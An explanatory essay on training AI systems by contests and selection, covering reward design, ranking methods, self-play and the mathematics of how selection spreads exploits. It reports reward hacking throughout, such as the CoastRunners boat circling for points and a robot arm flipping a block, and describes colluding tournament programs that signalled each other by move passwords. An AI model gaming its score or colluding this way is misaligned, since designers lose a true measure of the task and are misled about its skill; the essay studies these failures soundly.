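# Training AI by contest: what selection on a winning score rewards and what it misses

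## Contests, scores and selection: the background

Training by contest builds AI systems by using a program to compare candidates and using the results to shape the next round of candidates. Engineers use it when they can't write down how to do a task but think they can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Evolutionary algorithms, for example, breed from the candidates that score best. In self-play, a system trains against copies or past versions of itself. In some newer set-ups, a language model writes programs or prompts, and an automatic test determines which ones to keep. In each case a rule for winning stands in for the task, and a candidate can win under the rule without doing the task well, as in the standard example of a video game about boats.

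In 2016 OpenAI was training software agents on CoastRunners, a motorboat racing game. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016), most people understand the goal as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that agents with high scores would also finish the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark of how well learning systems race.

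The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. OpenAI reported that the circling scored more than a boat can by completing the course in the normal way. Better learning under the same scoring rule would therefore not have made the agent finish the course.

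The scoring rule came with the game and was not written by OpenAI. It presumably does little harm there, since human players mostly want to finish the race regardless of points. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, treats the points as a "shaping reward", meaning a small reward on the way to a goal that makes the goal easier to learn. Shaping rewards are known to be risky unless they are "potential-based", which means that the designer gives every state of the game $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$ and rewards the agent by $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$ (leaving aside any discounting of later rewards). The rewards around a circuit that ends where it began then add up to zero. In OpenAI's first-hand account, though, the points were simply the game's score, and there was no reward for finishing that they could have led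 up to. On that account, the researchers made a simpler mistake, which was to train on the wrong quantity.

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) later told a conference audience that there is no difference between the boat and a language model optimising some confusing reward that correlates with being helpful in conversation. He offered no experiment to support this, and a single boat is not enough evidence for it. The two are alike in that training raises a score that stands in for what the designers want. Only experiments on language models can show how often they raise the score without doing what the designers want.

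### The evolutionary loop, and what other methods share with it

An evolutionary algorithm works on a population of candidates. Each candidate is a data structure, analogous to a genome, which a program can turn into something that acts, such as the settings of a robot's controller or a piece of code. The algorithm repeats four steps.

1. Run every candidate on the task, usually in simulation.
2. Give each candidate a number, its fitness.
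3. Choose parents, favouring those with high fitness.
4. Copy the parents with small random changes, often mixing parts of two parents, and begin again with the copies.

The example in Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, is a legged robot. The experimenter measures how far each controller walks the robot before it falls, and breeds from the controllers that got farthest, in the hope that some of their offspring will get farther still. None of this needs biology. The same paper cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that evolution will occur wherever there is replication, variation and differential fitness. (Some researchers drop the fitness function altogether and let digital organisms compete for processor time or storage. They mostly do so to study evolution, and seldom to get a job done.)

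How strongly differences in fitness change who gets copied is the selection pressure, and the choice of rule in step 3 sets it. A gentle rule gives each candidate copies in proportion to its fitness, so that in a population of $N$ a candidate with fitness $f_i$ can expect

$$N \cdot \frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j}$$

copies in the next generation. Suppose someone had evolved the boats by this rule, starting from one boat that circles and scores 120 for every hundred boats that finish and score 100. (The numbers are invented, apart from the gap of 20 percent.) Leaving mutation aside, the ratio of circlers to finishers grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation, and the circlers are in the majority after 26 generations. A harsh rule that copies only the top scorer gets there in one. Either way the race itself has no part in the calculation, which runs on points alone.

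The real boat learned by reinforcement learning, where there is usually one policy and no population. A policy is a rule that maps situations to actions. The environment returns a reward at each time step, and the learner tries to make the total as large as it can. In the form most common today the policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and training nudges them uphill:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla J(\theta)$$

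Here $J(\theta)$ is the policy's expected total reward, the gradient $\nabla J$ points in the direction in which that total rises fastest, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Actions that tend to precede reward become more likely.

Lehman (2019) points out in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* that a fitness function covers a candidate's whole evaluation, while traditional reinforcement learning gets a reward at every time step. Evolution's feedback is therefore less precise. If a candidate wins, all of its behaviour goes into the next generation, including the moves that nearly lost the game and the habits that never came into play. A reinforcement learner can often trace the gain to the particular turn that hit the target. However, this difference matters less than it may seem for the gap between a score and a task, because both methods raise a number and neither receives any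 other information about what the designers intended.

Self-play is a way to supply opponents, and it works with either gradient updates or breeding. In a board game, the designers don't have to invent a score because the rules already determine who won. The drawback is that the result depends on the opponent, which changes during training.

### The terms, applied to the boat

| Term | Meaning | In CoastRunners |
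|---|---|---|
| Intended task | What the designers want done, whether or not anything measures it | Finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others |
| Contest | A training or test set-up that compares candidates and declares some better | Runs of the game, compared by points |
| Win condition | The rule that turns what happened in a contest into a winner or a ranking | More points is better |
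| Scorer | The program, judge or test suite that applies the win condition | The game's own points counter |
| Proxy objective | A measurable quantity that training optimises in place of the intended task | Points from targets |
| Fitness | The number that decides how many offspring or copies a candidate gets | Strictly none, as nobody bred the boats; total points would have served |
| Specification gaming | Satisfying the letter of the win condition without doing the intended task; one instance is an exploit | Circling in the lagoon |

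The win condition and the scorer are easy to confuse, and the boat example shows why they need separate names. The scorer worked correctly, because the boat hit real targets and received the points the rules assigned. The fault was in the win condition, which treated more points as better racing. In other cases the win condition is sensible but the scorer, the program that applies it, has a bug, which needs a different fix.

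Many authors use "reward hacking" for specification gaming, the term in this table. Lehman defines reward hacking in evolution as maximising the fitness function in unexpected ways without achieving the desired objective. His example, adapted from earlier work on AI safety, is an imaginary office-cleaning robot whose fitness function rewards each mess it cleans up, so it may score best by making new messes. He distinguishes this from negative side effects, where the robot reaches its goal but breaks a vase on the way.

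He also suspects that the problem is more common than the literature suggests, because experimenters who run into an exploit tend to see it as their own mistake, patch the fitness function, and publish only the version that worked.

### Three questions to keep apart

In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish three levels of specification. The *ideal specification* is what the designer wants, for example that a robot move a mug from one place to another within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else. The *design specification* is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The *revealed specification* is the behaviour people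 observe once the system is in use.

The revealed specification covers both the behaviour that the search finds under the contest's rule and the finished system's behaviour in other settings, but training by contest separates the two. This leaves three questions to ask about any contest.

Before training, one can examine what a rule rewards by reading the win condition and looking for easy ways to satisfy it. The boat's rule rewarded hitting targets, including the same three over and over.

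The result of selection depends on the search as well as on the rule. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, so the poorer one can produce a result closer to what the designer intended. A weaker learner might never have found the lagoon, and OpenAI might have gone on believing that its score measured racing. Lehman notes that, even with a correct objective, the search can settle on a policy that is only better than its near neighbours and still not what anyone wanted.

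Nobody knows how the boat agent would behave outside its contest, because OpenAI's post includes no trial on another course. Safety researchers call the general problem distributional shift. A system meets situations unlike those it trained on, and its behaviour there can be arbitrarily bad. Lehman treats this as a separate problem from reward hacking, and observes that experiments in evolutionary robotics often test a behaviour only in the exact situations used to evolve it. A better scoring rule would not help with this, because an agent could win the race without exploiting the scoring rule and still have learned only the bends of one course.

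Rudner and Toner think that simple failures, such as a simulated robot exploiting a bug in its simulator, are usually caught well before deployment. They worry more about the misspecifications that testing misses. That seems right. The boat's failure was visible to anyone who watched the screen for a minute, which is a reason not to base expectations too heavily on it.

### Exploits and legitimate surprises

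A strange winner may be an exploit, which gets the score without doing the intended task, or a legitimate surprise, which does the task in a way nobody expected.

Krakovna and colleagues give a clear example of a system exploiting a flawed reward and another of a system finding an unexpected way to achieve the intended goal. In the first, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. In the second, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished human experts and helped AlphaGo win the game, which was its intended goal. Krakovna and colleagues write that there is a spectrum between such cases and no objective way to tell the two kinds apart.

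They add that how to judge a loophole depends on the purpose of the contest. For someone testing a learning algorithm, an agent that finds a loophole is a good sign, because it shows that the algorithm can find high scores. The boat agent did very well by this standard, and OpenAI had included its game in a benchmark for learning systems.

Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, also opens with the boat and concedes that people tend to know reward hacking when they see it. He proposes a firmer definition, under which a system is reward hacking if pursuing the proxy makes it perform worse at the true objective. This helps in principle, but applying it requires an independent measure of the true objective, and designers often use a proxy because they don't have one.

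The hard case to classify is a robot that walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions and sorted them by type. They placed this one among the legitimate solutions, not with the misspecified fitness functions or the software bugs. It comes from 2015 work by Antoine Cully and others on a six-legged robot that could adapt to damage in under two minutes. Before any damage, the team used simulated evolution to build a large stock of different gaits, so that a robot with a broken leg would have alternatives to try.

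Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps a grid and searches for the fittest candidate in each cell rather than a single overall champion. Here each cell stood for one combination of the fractions of time that the robot's six feet spent touching the ground, and the winner was the fastest gait with that combination. One cell was for gaits in which no foot ever touched the ground. The team assumed it would stay empty, but the algorithm filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

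The gait scored zero foot contact only because the evaluation ignored the first few tenths of a second of each simulation, which would have included the robot's initial stance. The researchers left out those moments deliberately, to judge the repeating pattern that a gait settles into rather than the robot's starting position, so the exclusion is less of a loophole than it looks. The settled pattern does keep all six feet off the ground. The intended task was to collect varied ways of moving for a robot whose legs might break, and a gait that needs no feet is arguably a very good result for that task.

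Lehman and colleagues seem right to call the gait legitimate, but only because of what Cully's team wanted the gaits for. If the robot had been meant to carry a camera on its back, the same gait with the same score would have been an exploit.

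## How a task becomes a contest, and what ranking changes

CoastRunners has a built-in score and Go has a winner, but most of the work people want from AI systems has neither. Packing boxes, for example, has no winner, and a delivery company can make a profit without beating anyone. To turn such a task into a contest, designers first have to decide what counts as winning, and their methods differ mainly in how much information they keep about what happened.

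| How the contest makes a winner | What goes in | What comes out | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two scores head to head | Both candidates' scores under the same conditions | A win, a loss or a tie | The size of the gap, and whether either score was any good |
| Beating one's own recent results | One score and a store of recent scores | +1 or −1 | The distance from the threshold, and how hard that instance was |
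| Ranking the outcome in a total ordering | One outcome, a list of recent outcomes, and a rule for which of any two is better | A fraction between 0 and 1 | How much better one outcome is than another |
| Taking percentiles across many tasks | A score on every task and the best known score for each | A sorted profile | Which tasks the candidate failed |
| Asking a judge | Two attempts | A preference | The margin, and whatever the judge overlooked |

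### Making the winner

Head-to-head comparison needs only a shared setting and something to measure. *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which language models write competing programs, works this way. Each model keeps its own codebase through a multi-round tournament. In every round, it edits its code within a fixed turn limit, without seeing its rivals' code, and then an arena runs all the programs against one another. The arena may count eliminated opponents, resources or profit, but each round ends with a winner or a tie, so a program that doubles its profit still loses the round if another program earns more.

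A task with a single player has no rival to compare with, so Laterre, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Ranked Reward*, made an agent compete with its own recent past. The agent had to pack rectangular items so that the box around them had the smallest perimeter or, in three dimensions, the smallest surface. If $C$ is the cost of the box the agent needed and $C^*$ the cost of a perfect square or cube holding the same items with no gaps, the raw score is $r = C^*/C$, and a perfect packing scores 1. The algorithm stores the agent's last 250 scores and takes a chosen percentile of them, say the 75th, as a threshold $r_\alpha$. The agent then receives

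$$z = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } r > r_\alpha \text{ or } r = 1 \\ -1 & \text{if } r < r_\alpha \\ \pm 1 \text{ at random} & \text{if } r = r_\alpha < 1 \end{cases}$$

Deciding ties by coin toss stops the agent from collecting reward by repeating its usual result. As the agent improves, its stored scores rise and so does the threshold. With the threshold at the median, the agent in effect plays an opponent of equal strength. With the threshold at the 75th percentile, it wins about one game in four.

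With a threshold of 0.90, packings that score 0.91 and 0.99 earn the same +1, but discarding the difference can help. In the two-dimensional problem with ten items, a perfect packing scored 1 and the next best 0.96, and Laterre and colleagues think a learner working from raw scores may struggle to tell them apart. Ranking can widen that gap, so that the perfect packing always wins and the next best wins only half the time.

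The benefit of ranking was uneven. During training, when a tree search helped choose each move, every ranked version beat the unranked one. When the team tested the trained networks without the search, ranking made little difference in two dimensions. With ten items, the unranked network averaged 0.938, and the ranked ones ranged from 0.926 to 0.953 depending on the threshold. In three dimensions, ranking with the threshold at the median raised the average from 0.807 to 0.902. All the test problems came from cutting up a square or a cube, so a packing without gaps always existed, and the team concedes that this biases the evaluation.

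The method also has a weakness. Two players of a board game face the same position, but this agent is compared with its past scores on other sets of items, so a good packing of an awkward set can count as a loss. Laterre and colleagues tried having the agent replay the same problem several times, which should have fixed this, but saw no improvement, probably because their problems were all about equally hard. They recommend the method without replays only when that is the case.

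In board games, knowing only who won can be too little information. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, learns by default from whether it won, so its training doesn't reward winning quickly or by a large margin. Once ahead, it often plays weak moves, which occasionally lose it the game. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (Schmidt, Moran and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method that needs only an ordering of outcomes from the designer, for example that a fast win beats a slow win and a slow loss beats a fast one. After each game the player receives a reward $f$, the fraction of recent games whose outcome was worse, which is the chance of beating an outcome drawn at random from those games.

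They tested it on a toy game in which two chess kings try to get past each other to the far side of a board three squares wide and nine long. From many positions several moves win, some faster than others. Agents trained only on wins and losses took a long time to unlearn moves that ran out the clock against a perfect player, and even at the end of training they did not defend lost positions as well as possible. A hand-tuned reward for speed worked quickly, but it was the same formula the researchers used for the final test. The ordering-based agent started slowly, because it had no past games to compare with, and then learned to play well without anyone having to choose how much to reward speed.

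But an ordering can't express that moving from a narrow loss to a narrow win matters more than moving from a narrow win to a slightly wider one. Schmidt and colleagues address this by giving an outcome that beats another only on the tiebreak a fraction $\alpha$ of a point. Someone then has to choose $\alpha$, which is the kind of choice the method was meant to avoid.

DeepMind faced the problem on a larger scale in 2021 with XLand, a simulated 3D world that generates millions of games. Some offer far more reward than others. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues point out that an average over all the games would give too much weight to those with high rewards and could hide complete failure on a few rare ones. The lowest score would be no better a guide, since one impossible game would keep it at zero. Their solution has three steps.

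1. For each game, take the agent's score with the least favourable co-players in the current population.
2. Divide it by the score that the best mixture of known agents achieves in that game.
3. Sort the results over all games and read off the percentiles from 0 to 50.

This gives 51 numbers per agent. One agent counts as better than another only if none of its numbers is lower and at least one is higher, so many pairs have no winner. An agent that is expert at fewer than half the games and scores nothing at the rest gets zero throughout. The team intended this because it wanted broad ability. Sorting removes the names of the games, so two agents with identical profiles may fail at entirely different games. When other agents improve, the divisor rises, and the numbers fall for an agent that has not changed.

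A judge can pick a winner even when there is no score. Schmidt and colleagues compare their method to preference-based reinforcement learning, in which the only feedback is which of two actions or states is better. But with a judge, contestants win by doing whatever sways the judge. A later section covers the problems specific to contests before an audience.

### The case for opponents

Despite these losses, the best reason to use a contest instead of a set of marked exercises is that somebody has to keep writing harder exercises, and the learner stops improving when the writer runs out. According to OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, hand-made tasks limit the complexity of the agents' behaviour to the problems people manage to pose. An opponent that is also learning raises the standard without anyone having to write new tasks, and it keeps the difficulty about right. Laterre and colleagues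 note that every move leads to a win against a very weak opponent and to a loss against a very strong one, so neither result shows which moves were good.

OpenAI's simulated robots wrestled, kicked balls at a goal and tried to get past one another. At first they earned reward for standing up and moving, but the researchers faded this out until only winning and losing counted. The robots learned to tackle, duck and dive for the ball, though nobody had rewarded these moves. A robot trained at sumo also stayed upright in a simulated wind it had never encountered, while agents trained to walk in the ordinary way fell over immediately. But the robots fitted their tactics to the opponents they trained against and failed against new ones, until OpenAI trained each robot against a mixed pool of opponents that included older versions.

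Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models through self-play on games, aiming to improve their reasoning outside those games. One model played both sides of noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a miniature form of poker) and a simple negotiation game. The winner scored +1 and the loser −1, and a draw scored 0. The training included no mathematics problems. Because the first player often has an advantage, the team kept a running average of results for each role in each game and rewarded the model only for doing better than that average. Without this correction, the reasoning the model wrote out before a move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its benchmark average fell from 44 to 40 percent.

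With the correction, Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with no instruction training, improved from an average of 34.0 to 44.5 percent on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised its average to 39.7 percent. Training on poker alone raised it to 43.4 percent, which is most of the gain. Models that had already had more training improved less: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a model that had learned from DeepSeek's reasoning system gained 1.4. Part of Qwen's large gain therefore plausibly came from learning to use abilities it already had. Liu and colleagues ruled out one version of this explanation, because training against an opponent that moved at random made the model collapse.

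Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with training against fixed opponents. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, the trained model's win rate rose from 0 to 62.5 percent, while the self-play model won between 50 and 53 percent of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. They interpreted the rise to 62.5 percent as exploitation of a static opponent. It could equally be a sign of learning, and their better evidence is that training against the fixed opponent produced smaller gains on the benchmarks. The steady self-play win rate isn't evidence of progress either, because a model that had stopped learning would also win about half its games against its earlier self. The evidence that the self-play model was improving came from the outside benchmarks.

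Their results show how much a win rate depends on the opponent. The team trained three specialists, one per game, and tried them on a dice game that none had practised. The negotiation specialist won 98.6 percent of its games against Gemini-2.0-Flash but 1.1 percent against the other two specialists.

### What play can test that unit tests cannot

Contests are also useful for testing, particularly when there is no known correct answer. Programmers usually check code with unit tests, which run a piece of it on given inputs and compare the output with the correct one. *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* (Danassis, 2025) uses a task for which nobody could write down the correct output. Two delivery companies bid for parcels one at a time, and the lower bid wins each job. Each company then plans routes for two vehicles of limited capacity, and the company with the higher profit wins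 the match. A good bid depends on which parcels the company already has, which may come up later and what the rival will do. Taking an early job at a loss can increase total profit if later jobs lie along the same road.

Fifty-seven programs competed. Four language models from mid-2025 (GPT-5 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek's R1) wrote 40 of them under five prompting methods. Students on a postgraduate course wrote 12 in 2020, and members of a university laboratory wrote five simple baselines. In each tournament, every program played every other program twice, swapping companies between matches so that neither kept the better vehicles. The twelve tournaments used four road maps and had 38,304 matches in total.

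Student programs took the first five places, and the best of them won 97 percent of its matches. Of the 40 programs written by language models, 33 finished below a baseline that estimates an average delivery cost and bids that amount for every parcel. Almost all the generated code was free of syntax errors, but it had other faults, such as ignoring time limits or failing to deliver parcels it had won. The researchers had the models fix every such bug they could find before the tournament, so these programs worked but played badly. When the team gave GPT-5 Pro the winning student's code and asked for improvements, the revised program came tenth.

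The comparison is not quite even. Eight of the student programs were the leaders of a class knockout and four were chosen for doing well against the baselines, although the researchers also had to discard many generated programs to get 40 that ran. Crashes counted against the students, since a student program that crashed forfeited the match, and one crashed 184 times. The ranking of students above language models dates from 2025 and may well not hold if the contest is rerun with newer models. The case for testing by play doesn't depend on that ranking, because the matches showed differences between programs that had all passed the same debugging.

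The format also mattered. Danassis warns that the leaders of a knockout are not necessarily the best entrants, and some of those eight students' programs lost to the simple baselines when every program played every other.

### Ranking discards margins

The logistics agents were meant to maximise profit, but the published ranking counts matches won. A company that wins narrowly gets the same credit as one that ruins its rival. Suppose candidate A scores 10 in every game, while candidate B scores 11 in 60 percent of games and 0 in the rest. B's average is $0.6 \times 11 = 6.6$, so A is the better choice for anyone who wants a high average score. But B beats A in 60 percent of their games, so a ranking by wins puts B first.

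A still ranks below B under the finer-grained reward of Schmidt and colleagues. Suppose the pool of recent games holds equal numbers from both candidates, and ties count as half. B's outcomes then beat 55 percent of the pool on average, and A's beat 45 percent. The ranking shows that 11 is better than 10 and 10 is better than 0, but not that the second gap is ten times the first. Ratings computed from wins also leave out the size of the gaps. They have a further problem when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which the section on scoring against rivals discusses.

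Whether dropping the margin matters depends on the intended task. It does no harm in chess, where a crushing win counts no more than a narrow one, but in parcel delivery the margin is what designers care about. They can put it back into the reward, but then they have to decide how much each extra point should count. In KataGo, a Go program, the reward grows with the size of the win along a curve that its developer tuned by hand.

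### Winner-take-all favours variance

Prizes that go only to the top change the result again. Suppose a score of 2.5 is needed to win, and scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. An entrant's chance of reaching 2.5 is

$$P = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{2.5 - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A steady entrant with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gets there in 0.6 percent of tries. An erratic one with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 2 gets there in 6.7 percent. The entrant that is worse on average is nearly eleven times as likely to reach the winning score.

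The bar of 2.5 is realistic, since the best of a hundred steady entrants would score roughly that. In a single duel between the same two entrants, the steady one would win about 59 percent of the time. The erratic entrant has the advantage when the bar is high, which with these numbers means anywhere above 0.5.

By this reasoning, a high threshold in Ranked Reward should favour erratic packing, but the evidence is mixed. In two dimensions with ten items and no search, the network trained at the 75th percentile had a slightly lower average than the unranked one and about twice the spread. The network trained at the 90th percentile, where the effect should be stronger, had a higher average than the unranked one and only a little more spread. Laterre and colleagues do report that learning became less stable at high thresholds, but they suspect the simpler explanation that an agent which almost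 never wins gets too little information about what it did well.

### When entrants can affect each other's scores

Economists studied ranked rewards as a way of paying people. In 1981 Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen modelled two workers whose output is effort plus luck. The one with the higher output gets a prize $W_1$ and the other gets $W_2$. Each worker does best to raise effort $e$ until

$$C'(e) = (W_1 - W_2)\, g(0)$$

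Here $C'(e)$ is the cost of a little more effort, and $g(0)$ is the probability density of the two workers' luck being equal, which measures how likely a little more effort is to change who wins. If luck varies more, $g(0)$ falls and the gap between the prizes has to grow. With the right gap, workers who don't mind risk put in the same effort as they would under an ideal wage per unit of output. The employer only has to see who did better, and luck that affects both workers equally cancels out.

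That cancelling is an advantage of ranking, and it is why both programs in the logistics matches bid for the same parcels. Ranked Reward loses this advantage because it compares scores from different problems.

In a 1989 paper, Lazear added that a worker can also come first by reducing a rival's output, and that a wider gap between prizes rewards sabotage as well as effort. He argued that employers should narrow the gap where workers are able to hurt one another. Under selection by rank, an agent can likewise win by raising its own score or lowering its rivals' scores, even if nobody intends harm. Agents can affect each other's scores in an auction, though not when they pack separate boxes. Danassis lists losing a bid on purpose, to influence a rival's later choices, among the strategies open to an agent.

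Entrants can also raise each other's scores. *Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels* (2018) uses this deliberately, giving the winner of a tournament everybody's payoffs to entice the agents to collude. The best-known case arose in 2004, in a revival of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Every program plays many rounds against every other, and the highest total wins. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, had won Axelrod's own tournaments.

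The organisers of the revival invited researchers to enter more than one program, and a team from Southampton entered several that worked together. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) describe the method in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*. The programs could not send each other messages, so each opened with a fixed sequence of moves that served as a password. Some leagues garbled a share of the moves at random, so the team used error-correcting codes to get the password through. A program that recognised the team's leader then cooperated to the end of the game while the leader defected, but it defected throughout against strangers.

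Over a game of 200 rounds, ignoring the rounds spent on the password, each servant gives its leader $200 \times 5 = 1{,}000$ points, compared with 600 for honest cooperation. A stranger who learns to defect back gets about 200 from the same servant, so each extra servant adds about 800 points to the leader's lead over that stranger. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Slany and Kienreich, who had entered a rival team, gives the results for the league without noise. Southampton took the first three places with 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511 points, and the best program outside the team scored 100,611. It is uncertain how many of the 223 entries were Southampton's. A press article, *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, put the number at 60, while Slany and Kienreich counted 112 but were not sure that all of them were colluding.

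The University of Southampton (2004) announced that its winning agents had colluded "rather than compete with each other". They broke no rule, but the winning total no longer measured how well a strategy plays, which is what Axelrod had wanted to know. In the team's later experiments, the leader played tit-for-tat against all outsiders, so whatever it gained over an ordinary tit-for-tat entry came from its servants, the colluding agents that gave it points. Slany and Kienreich had tried to go further by submitting over 10,000 clones, but the organisers admitted only one. They calculate that 100 more servants would have lifted their leader from sixth place to first, with no change in how it played.

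For 2005 the organisers added a league with one entry per team. Slany and Kienreich came second and at first suspected that some programs near the bottom were feeding points to the winner. But they found that the same programs also gave in to their own entry, although they had made no arrangement with anyone, and concluded that the pattern was most likely an accident. They argue that no general procedure can decide whether a set of programs is colluding. They had also shown how to get around a limit on entries by entering a program in the 2004 competition under the invented name Constantin Ionescu.

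Nobody bred new programs from the 2004 results, but Rogers and colleagues report that their team also held up in "ecological" tournaments, where a strategy's score decides how many copies of it play in the next round. One would expect such a team to run out of servants before long, because their poor scores would leave them few copies.

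## What selection on a score favours

When a score decides how many copies each candidate gets, some traits spread and others die out. Biologists have an exact formula for this. George Price, an American chemist who took up population genetics in London, published it in 1970. Let $z_i$ be the amount of some trait in candidate $i$, $w_i$ the number of copies that candidate gets, and $\Delta z_i$ the difference between the average trait of its copies and its own. Then

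$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)}{\bar w}$$

The left side is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. The covariance term measures selection and is positive when candidates with more of the trait get more copies. Dividing by the average number of copies, $\bar w$, removes the effect of the whole population growing or shrinking. The transmission term covers changes to the trait during copying, such as mutation or the loss of something a candidate had only by luck. It weights each change by $w_i$ because a change in the copies of a candidate with ten affects the average more than the same change in the copy of a candidate with one.

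The equation can be derived without assumptions about biology. The next generation's average is $\sum w_i(z_i + \Delta z_i)/\sum w_i$, and subtracting $\bar z$ and rearranging gives the two terms. The equation alone can't predict future generations, because someone has to measure or assume the covariance again for each one.

The trait can be anything that can be expressed as a number, such as walking speed, lines of code or time spent circling in a lagoon. The formula does not include the intended task. Any heritable trait that goes along with a high score will therefore become more common, whether or not the designers had it in mind, unless copying errors cancel the gain. Even a trait that doesn't help can spread. If the best walker of a generation also happens to wave one leg, its offspring will wave a leg too. In a more serious example from Lehman, a credit-scoring program bred for accuracy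 might end up basing its decisions on a borrower's race.

### Skill and exploit gain

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a candidate's score is the sum of its skill (how well it does the intended task) and its exploit gain (points it gets in some other way). Both are normally distributed, and skill has a standard deviation of 1. Each round keeps the top 10 percent of candidates and makes ten exact copies of each survivor.

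The top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. Breeders call this number the selection intensity. If $S$ is the score and $\sigma_S$ its standard deviation, the average of a trait $T$ changes by

$$1.755 \times \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(T, S)}{\sigma_S}$$

which is Price's covariance term for this selection rule.

| Exploit gain | Correlation of score with skill | Rise in score | Change in skill | Share of the rise from exploits |
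|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation 0.5, independent of skill | 0.89 | 1.96 | +1.57 | 20% |
| Deviation 3, independent of skill | 0.32 | 5.55 | +0.55 | 90% |
| Deviation 3, correlation −0.5 with skill | −0.19 | 4.64 | −0.33 | More than all of it |

When skill and exploit gain are independent, each contributes to the rise in score in proportion to its variance. If exploit gain has a standard deviation of 3, its variance is 9 and skill's is 1, so exploit gain accounts for 90 percent of the rise. Compared with the contest where the deviation is 0.5, the score rises nearly three times as much, but skill rises only about a third as much. A developer who saw only the scores would think the contest with the larger deviation was going much better.

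Skill and exploit gain may plausibly be negatively correlated wherever the exploit takes time away from the task, as circling did for the boat. Selection then lowers skill if the correlation is below $-1/\sigma_E$, where $\sigma_E$ is the standard deviation of exploit gain. For a standard deviation of 3, the threshold is about −0.33. If exploit gain varies less than skill does, no correlation is negative enough to make skill fall, at least when both are normally distributed.

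Luck behaves differently from an exploit. Suppose the extra points, with deviation 0.5, came from easy opponents. The survivors would still average 1.96 above the old mean, but their copies would average only 1.57 above it, because copying doesn't pass on easy opponents. The transmission term takes back the other 0.39. An exploit in the code or the network's weights stays, and the next round adds to it. (A similar split, applied to evolved prompts, comes up in the section on scoring against rivals.)

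### Rare exploits and large searches

A normal distribution suits an exploit that every candidate uses a little. Many exploits are all or nothing. If 1 candidate in 1,000 has one, the chance that a search through $n$ candidates includes it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

This comes to 10 percent for 100 candidates and 86 percent for 2,000. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the same point about language models that write many answers and return the highest-scoring one.

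Honest skill improves much more slowly with the size of the search. The most skilled of 100 candidates averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the most skilled of 2,000 averages 3.4. Suppose the rare exploit is worth 10 points and has nothing to do with skill. The top scorer's skill then goes up, down and up again:

| Candidates searched | Chance of at least one exploiter | Average skill of the top scorer |
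|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 2,000 | 86% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 1.5 |

In a small search the winner is usually just good at the task, but in a larger one it is usually an exploiter with ordinary skill. With 10,000 candidates there are about ten exploiters, and the most skilled of them wins, so the winner's skill recovers somewhat.

Across the whole population, the score in this example correlates with skill at 0.95, higher than in any of the three normal cases. A developer who checked the score against real skill in a random sample of 100 candidates would probably see no exploiters and conclude that the score was excellent.

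Breeding then multiplies whatever the search finds. In a two-way tournament, the algorithm draws two candidates at random and copies the better one. A candidate without the exploit gets copied only when neither of the two has it, so the share of non-exploiters is squared in every generation. If exploiters start as a fraction $p$ of the population, the non-exploiting share after $n$ generations is

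$$(1-p)^{2^n}$$

If one candidate in 1,000 is an exploiter at the start, the share of exploiters reaches 3 percent after five generations, 64 percent after ten and 98 percent after twelve. Someone who checked a few random candidates after five generations would probably find no exploiters.

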